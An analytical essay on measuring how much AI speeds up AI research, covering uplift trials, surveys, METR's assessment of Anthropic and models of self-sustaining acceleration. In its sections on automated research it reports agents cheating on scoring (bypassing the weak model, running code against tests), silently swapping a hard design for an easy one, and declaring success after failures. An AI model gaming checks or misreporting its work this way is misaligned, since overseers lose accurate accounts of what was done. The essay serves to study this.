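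Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, which made the researcher's choices easier to beat. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a researcher's week is treated, as a rough approximation, as a mix of these two kinds of moment, the AI would make better choices overall only if the researcher could have done better in more than two-thirds of them.

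The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent still matters, because both models were tested on the same moments. A second opinion that is often right when the researcher is wrong would be valuable, provided she can tell when to take it.

### Whole research projects

A better test is to give agents an entire project. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in AI safety, where the task was to train a strong model using only the answers of a much weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak model gets 60 per cent on a test and the strong model would get 80 if trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70 has recovered half the gap.

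Two researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work, and recovered 23 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its ideas. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

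The comparison between the people and the agents was uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were refining existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. However, the agents' extra time cost only $22 an hour.

The agents' methods did not always work beyond the tasks they were developed on. On tasks the agents had not seen, their best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. Their second-best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single early trial with a simple scoring method, but Anthropic also observed that its agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models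 and data they are given.

Some of the agents cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. On a task of predicting whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They conclude in a longer account of the project that the main bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measurements that agents can't satisfy by accident or by cheating.

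*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports less success with a looser assignment, in which agents were meant to turn an idea into a finished machine-learning paper with very little human help. Trehan and Chopra started from more than 135 published papers and narrowed the agents' proposals to four ideas. Three of those projects failed.

In one case, the agent was supposed to combine two complicated methods, one for modelling an environment and one for planning within it. Training was slow, and after only 1 per cent of the steps, the agent replaced the design with a much simpler standard one and called this more efficient. The code then ran, but it no longer tested the idea. Agents also reverted to outdated software despite instructions, forgot settings they had already chosen, and declared success after obvious failures.

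The fourth project produced a paper that was accepted at a conference requiring AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra had chosen which ideas to pursue, and they worked with the agent to tone down its overoptimistic claims.

Their agents ran on models from 2025, so some of these problems, such as forgetting earlier decisions, have probably become rarer. Replacing a hard problem with an easier one without saying so is more worrying, because Anthropic's agents did something similar with a newer model. An agent that does this saves its supervisor no time unless she can spot the substitution quickly.

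### Experiments on uplift

The best way to measure how much more people get done with AI is to decide at random when they may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces.

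Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, an uplift of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent. The developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, so they were choosing to use tools that slowed them down.

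This result comes from a narrow setting, so quoting it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers, as people often do, goes too far. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The trial also ended in June 2025, when coding agents were far weaker than they are now. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, though on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server.

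METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results METR (2026) published in February suggested a speedup but did not rule out a slowdown for either group. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

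METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers' reluctance to work without AI interfered with the experiment. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

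An experiment can miss a large effect if developers hold back even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose nine of a developer's ten tasks take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the experiment finds no uplift.

It was also unclear how many hours to count for each task, because developers running several agents worked on other things while they waited. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and is redesigning the study.

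### Surveys, and why self-reports mislead

Now that the experiment has run into problems, most recent estimates of uplift come from asking people. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. It asked in three ways how much more *value* they produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked how much *faster* they did their tasks, the median answer was 3 times.

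Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers are known to overestimate their gains.

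People find it very hard to judge how long their work would have taken under other circumstances. The developers in METR's trial had just finished their tasks and still misjudged AI's effect on their completion time by about 40 percentage points. METR's survey may contain the same error. Its respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times more valuable in March 2025, when developers in the trial were slower with AI. Both results could be right, since the two groups were different people doing different work, but a speedup recalled a year later is weak evidence.

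Another problem is that AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI, she finishes the same work in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building dashboards that would have taken 200 hours without AI. She has done 240 hours' worth of work in 40, so she might say that AI makes her six times faster. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 20 hours of her old work, she has produced 1.5 times as much value. METR thinks this is one reason its respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value.

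Written records are more reliable than memory, but they don't solve this problem. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used the logs of seven of its technical staff to estimate that the tasks they did with coding agents would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without them, but its author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

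Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

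In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The March poll was larger and asked a better question, but the respondents were still people who build the product.

The experiments probably underestimate uplift and the surveys probably overestimate it, so an average uplift between 1x and 2x is plausible for technical workers in early 2026. Staff at the leading AI companies may well gain more, because they get the newest models first and use them more.

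### Amdahl's law

An uplift of around 2 can look hard to square with a model that speeds up code 52-fold. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how both can be true. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of a ten-hour job ten times faster. Those eight hours shrink to 0.8, but the other two remain, so the job takes 2.8 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80 per cent instantly, the job would still take two hours, so it could never become more than five times faster.

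| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speedup if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Code review limits how much time faster coding can save. At most software companies, another engineer reads each change before it goes into the shared codebase. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI writes it in 24 minutes, the total falls from 300 minutes to 84, and review takes up 71 per cent of that. Halving the review time would then save 30 minutes, while making the AI ten times faster again would save less than 22.

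Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers began to produce far more code and human review became a bottleneck. The company now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. That is useful, since the original engineers had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

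A company can also get around the limit by reviewing less carefully, but it will then seem to speed up only until the bugs cause trouble. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. Each line could then take longer to review while the number of lines grows.

Under Amdahl's law, the share of AI research that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole process can go. Anthropic argues that this share is small because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while choosing the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5 per cent and AI did the rest instantly, researchers could work up to 20 times faster. Today's agents are a long way from that, given how often OpenAI's researchers have to step in. Correcting agents also takes some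 time that researchers didn't have to spend before they used agents.

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs its parts in fixed proportions, which isn't quite true of research. A researcher with cheap code can run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's time-horizon paper, allowed for this when he worked out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implied about uplift. The simplest formula that Kwa (2026) used is

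U = M^β

Here U is the researcher's uplift, M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that coding took half of their time and that AI didn't help with the other half. With M equal to 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The uplift barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. Under the fixed proportions of Amdahl's law, researchers who spent half their time coding would have had no use for more than twice as much code, so they wouldn't have produced eight times as much.

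It could make sense if much of the extra code is padding or has little value. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now about 1.8 times as long for the same task, the real increase is closer to 4.4-fold. Kwa also thinks AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and with both adjustments the uplift falls to about 2. But even a 1.3-fold speedup on everything besides coding would raise his simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

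Kwa's best guess is that coding agents provide about a 2.5-fold uplift at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. This estimate is well below the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and above most answers in METR's wider survey, roughly as one would expect for heavy users with early access.

AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers more than it speeds up the company's overall progress, because experiments also need computing power. In April 2026, the company said the effect of AI on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. By November, METR had concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

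## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

When most researchers ask whether AI progress has sped up, they mean whether the time horizon is doubling more quickly than it used to. If it keeps doubling every seven months, progress may be very fast but it isn't speeding up in this sense, even though the time horizon grows by more hours each year than the year before.

Whether progress has sped up depends partly on the unit used to measure it. If a horizon grows from one hour to two, and then from two to four in the same length of time, its growth has sped up when measured in hours but stayed steady when measured in doublings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as fast on a particular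 scale, and a speedup that appears on several scales is more convincing than a large one on a single scale.

### How quickly time horizons double

METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time have fallen. The wait was about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. Newsroom America reports about four months for the plot that METR updated in November 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues give about 3.6 months in the update itself. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if every four months, and 10 if every 3.6 months.

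The fall in doubling time from seven months to four is much too large to come from errors in the human timings, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis never changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The fall from four months to 3.6 is only 10 per cent, so it is weak evidence of further speedup.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's strongest programmers set the times for the hardest tasks. Those times would then be shorter than a typical professional would need. Only recent models can do these tasks, so their horizons would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than measured.

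Changing the tasks can also change the trend, even if the models stay the same. When a model passes nearly every task in the set, estimates of how it would do on longer ones are extrapolated from the fitted curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an update in January 2026 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Adding long tasks replaces some of this extrapolation with data, which can raise or lower the newest models' horizons without changing GPT-2's. The new tasks may also be easier or harder for AI than old tasks of the same length.

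This makes it risky to compare old horizons with the latest ones. In March 2025, the best horizon on the old tasks was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one about every 4.2 months. This calculation is crude, but it roughly matches METR's fitted trends.

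Naam doubts that the trend applies to real work. At 80 per cent success, the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short time, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But progress on well-defined, automatically marked tasks could easily be faster than progress in ordinary research.

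### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more formal test. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. For each measure, it compares eight possible curves, ranging in speed from a straight line, which means constant progress, to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a particular date.

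A flexible curve can fit old data well and still be useless for prediction, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to write out their reasoning before they answer) and one for all other models. A single straight line was the best predictor on only one of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. They arrived in 2024, around when developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so Epoch AI can't say which of these changes mattered most.

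Epoch AI also can't tell whether progress is still accelerating. Two straight lines, which show progress speeding up once and then continuing at the faster rate, predicted the data only slightly better than several curves that show progress still getting faster.

WeirdML showed no speedup. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The result may reflect a lack of data, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. It is also consistent with the speedup coming mostly from training on particular kinds of task.

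The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on coding and mathematics. Developers have targeted both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. The three measures therefore provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

AI probably did not cause the speed-up in 2024. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code, and in METR's trial in the first half of 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. Reasoning models were mainly a human invention, and a new training method can produce rapid gains for a while without any feedback loop.

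Revenue offers a way to check for acceleration without relying on benchmarks, but it can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger share of it, without either company needing to speed up. The same thing can happen to a chart of the best AI models when a company that improves quickly takes the lead. Following a single company over time avoids this problem.

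### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether AI is now speeding up its own development, though it covers only one company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

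METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not try the models itself. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company long before its public release, and some models are never released.

For its main measurement, METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the earlier period came after reasoning models had appeared, so this speedup is separate from the one in 2024.

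The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

This is an example of Lewis's problem with units. Anthropic's models now get nearly full marks on many of its benchmarks, so their scores increasingly depend on a few hard ones. The analyst has to assume how much harder those are than the rest. Assuming a large gap makes the newest models appear to be improving much faster, but most of that speedup disappears if the gap is small.

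METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. If so, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores could be distorting the comparison and 1.9 is probably closer.

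Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later improvement look like a bigger change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. But the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, which strengthens the case that the change has lasted. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

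METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR calculated from numbers in Anthropic's private risk report for August that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just below the twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety framework.

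### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the *current* acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up progress. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

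Hiring alone is not a very convincing explanation for the speedup, because the leading laboratories were already adding staff quickly, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Hiring would have had to become considerably faster or better to explain the change.

The timing is a bigger difficulty for the 80 per cent figure. The faster trend begins in October 2025, when AI probably helped researchers only modestly. If AI was the main cause by October 2026, its contribution must have grown a great deal. Either overall progress kept getting faster through the year, or the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew. Both are possible, and the other causes could have faded because new training methods often bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. But there are too few models to tell which happened from their scores alone, so METR's guess must depend a lot on the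 evidence that Anthropic redacted.

METR writes that the evidence it saw often had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a reader would need to judge the cause. Outsiders can examine at least part of the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to trust METR about its cause.

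METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs that this might change. For now, AI is mostly making human researchers faster, which raises the question of how much faster they would have to be to explain any speed-up in AI progress.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

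Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold, perhaps tenfold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her argument begins with the two things that make a model more capable. One is training compute. The other is software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods that get more out of each unit of compute. Cotra multiplies the two to get "effective compute", so their growth rates add up. Let c be the growth rate from training compute and s the growth rate from software. If total progress doubles while training compute grows as before, software has to grow at a new rate, s′, such that:

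s′ + c = 2(s + c)

Dividing by s gives:

s′/s = 2 + c/s

If software and training compute used to contribute equally, c/s is 1 and software progress has to become three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers then need experiments to make software progress, and experiments need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, using a common formula from economics (called Cobb-Douglas):

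software progress = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on its old path, doubling software progress takes four times as much effective labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes two years' worth of progress in one year also uses up two years' worth of easy ideas. If each year's worth of progress doubles the work needed for the next improvement, a year at double the old pace quadruples it. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new speed. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 for this reason, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

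This matches informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic employees, voting with emoji, said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

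A tenfold uplift is also a very demanding claim. Cotra describes it as every researcher getting ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, with thinking, reading and typing all ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, the work AI doesn't speed up could have taken at most a tenth of a researcher's time before AI, which is hard to believe when agents still need frequent help with tasks of a few hours. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered even a fourfold uplift of this kind very unlikely.

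The answer depends heavily on the speedup Cotra starts from. The table applies her formulas to several of METR's figures. It assumes that software and training compute used to contribute equally and that AI caused the whole speedup, and it omits the final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Speedup in overall progress | Speedup in software progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
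| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3, which corresponds to an uplift of 2.6 to 25. Other estimates are much closer to the lower end. Kwa's best guess for the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic was about 2.5, which would produce an overall speedup of about 1.3. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March would produce a speedup of 1.5. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Newer models may well have raised the uplift since spring, but the uplift would have had to double or triple within months to explain a speedup of 1.9 by itself.

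Another weak point is the split between software and training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that changing some statistical assumptions can shift estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. If software used to provide three-quarters of total growth, software progress would have to become 2.3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and researchers would need an uplift of about 5. If software used to provide only a quarter, its progress would have to become 5 times as fast, and researchers would need an uplift of 25.

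Epoch AI also suggests that much apparent algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and that some important improvements bring larger gains as training compute grows. If so, software and compute don't make separate contributions that can be multiplied together. A company might also speed up its progress by spending more on data, without its researchers working any faster. Cotra's argument is a good guide to what a doubling would imply if only AI labour had changed, but an implausibly large answer may mean that something else changed too.

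### The role of experimental compute

Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic also increased its experimental compute (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, because otherwise they can't test their extra ideas.

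Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's that resembles Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI multiplies effective labour by K and the company responds by multiplying its experimental compute by K, software progress also rises by a factor of K. Labour gets 55 per cent of the credit and compute gets 45 per cent, because those are their exponents. According to an AI-written summary of Barlark's post *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and 36 per cent to experimental compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due to something else.

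The argument removes much of the difficulty with Cotra's tenfold uplift. She needed such a large figure because she kept experimental compute on its old path, so all the extra progress had to come from labour. If compute rises along with labour, the uplift needed equals the speedup in software progress, shown in the middle column of the table. An overall speedup of 1.9 then requires an uplift of about 2.8, close to Kwa's estimate, instead of 7.8.

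Some of the interviews also support Tadepalli. One researcher told METR that code no longer held them back, only a shortage of ideas and compute. When code is easier to write, researchers naturally run more experiments.

However, this is evidence that Anthropic had a reason to increase its experimental compute, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did so. Experimental compute could explain a speedup only if its growth had also accelerated. Anthropic's revenue was already growing about tenfold a year before the speedup, and any rapid growth in compute then would be part of the baseline.

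Tadepalli also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, and concedes that this is probably false. A company that wants more chips for experiments must buy them in a tight market or take them from training or paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles its experimental compute. A company that quadrupled its compute would then be paying more than six times as much for the last chip as for the first. Chip prices seem unlikely to rise that steeply, but the revenue lost by turning customers away might.

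Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust. For slow adjustment to bring AI's share to 80 per cent, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe because the company constantly reviews how it uses its chips. Labour might instead matter much more than compute, but leading AI companies appear to spend less on staff than on experimental compute. If they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight should be below 55 per cent.

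Part of the disagreement is about how to divide the credit for a joint effect. Suppose AI doubles effective labour, the company doubles its experimental compute in response, and the pace of software progress doubles. AI alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast as before, and the extra compute alone would have made it 1.37 times as fast. AI's share of the gain is 46 per cent if we count what AI would have added without the extra compute, or 63 per cent if we count what would be lost by removing AI and keeping the compute. If the company would never have bought the extra compute without AI, then AI is responsible for the whole gain.

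Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted in this last way, crediting AI with the effects of the compute that AI made worthwhile. If so, METR's 80 per cent and Tadepalli's 44 per cent could both be right. Tadepalli's figure is more useful for someone deciding whether to restrict experimental compute, because it implies that faster researchers would achieve much less without more chips.

Data could settle part of the dispute. If Anthropic's experimental compute stayed on its old path after October 2025, either researchers have gained far more from AI than most outside estimates suggest, or overall progress has sped up by less than a factor of two. If it grew two or three times faster than that path, a much smaller gain from AI would be enough to explain a doubling of the pace. METR's public assessment does not verify how Anthropic divided its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding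 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish this information, and gives a snapshot of the company's own. A snapshot can't show whether the share for experiments has risen, so settling the question would require figures going back to at least 2024.

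## When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the doubling may depend on a growing supply of staff and chips. The acceleration sustains itself only if it would continue after that supply stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this from an equation economists use for technology in general.

### From Jones's equation to the AI loop

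In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that the speed of invention depends on how many people do research and on how much they have already discovered. With A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the number of researchers, his equation is:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^φ

The dot stands for a rate of change, so Ȧ is how much efficiency improves in a year. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities. If λ is 0.5, one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more improvement. φ measures the effect of past progress. Earlier discoveries can help with later ones, which raises φ, or use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

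Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is progress in percentage terms:

g = Ȧ / A = L^λ × A^(φ − 1)

Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed while efficiency quadruples. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate halves. Progress continues but fades, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. If φ is 1, the growth rate stays the same and efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If φ is 1.5, the growth rate doubles, and progress accelerates even with no added researchers.

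In traditional industries, φ is well below 1. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when they leave out AI's own contribution to research.

AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Let c be the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and s the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to capability. A one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by c per cent, which speeds up improvement by s × c per cent. Adding this to the direct effect of past progress gives the total elasticity, and the acceleration sustains itself if:

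φ + s × c > 1

For example, if φ is 0.4, s is 0.4 and c is 2, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments halves s, the total falls to 0.8 and progress fades because the loop, though still there, is too weak. Engineers have long used better chips to run the software they design the next chips with, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, but semiconductor research still needed more and more people.

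Ord describes differential equations of this general type as a common way to model explosive growth from self-improvement. If the total elasticity stayed constant above 1, efficiency would reach infinity on a particular date. That can't happen in reality, so the elasticities must eventually fall. The condition shows only whether progress would accelerate from where it is now.

### Putting numbers on the condition

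It is very hard to measure these elasticities one by one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort, which takes the place of L in Jones's equation. If k is the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, then s equals λ × k. As long as φ is below 1, the condition can be rearranged as:

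λ / (1 − φ) × k × c > 1

The first term is the return to research. Economists can estimate it from past growth rates, because efficiency grows steadily only when rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories and the total stock of AI chips, which the paper uses as stand-ins for research effort, have grown at about the same rate, so the return to research is about 1.

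Cunningham and colleagues estimate c from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each extra point is the same proportional gain. On this scale, c is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI.

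The condition is then 1 × k × 6.5 > 1, so k must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

At exactly this threshold, the loop is just strong enough to sustain itself. Tripling efficiency adds 7 ECI points, which triple research effort, and it has taken a tripling of effort to keep efficiency tripling every year.

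The paper's estimate of the actual response is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Even if research effort had risen by that much, the gain per point would be:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

This is about 9 per cent. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only 1.9-fold, and the company has to make up the difference with more people and chips. The calculation is slightly inconsistent because the staff reported their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

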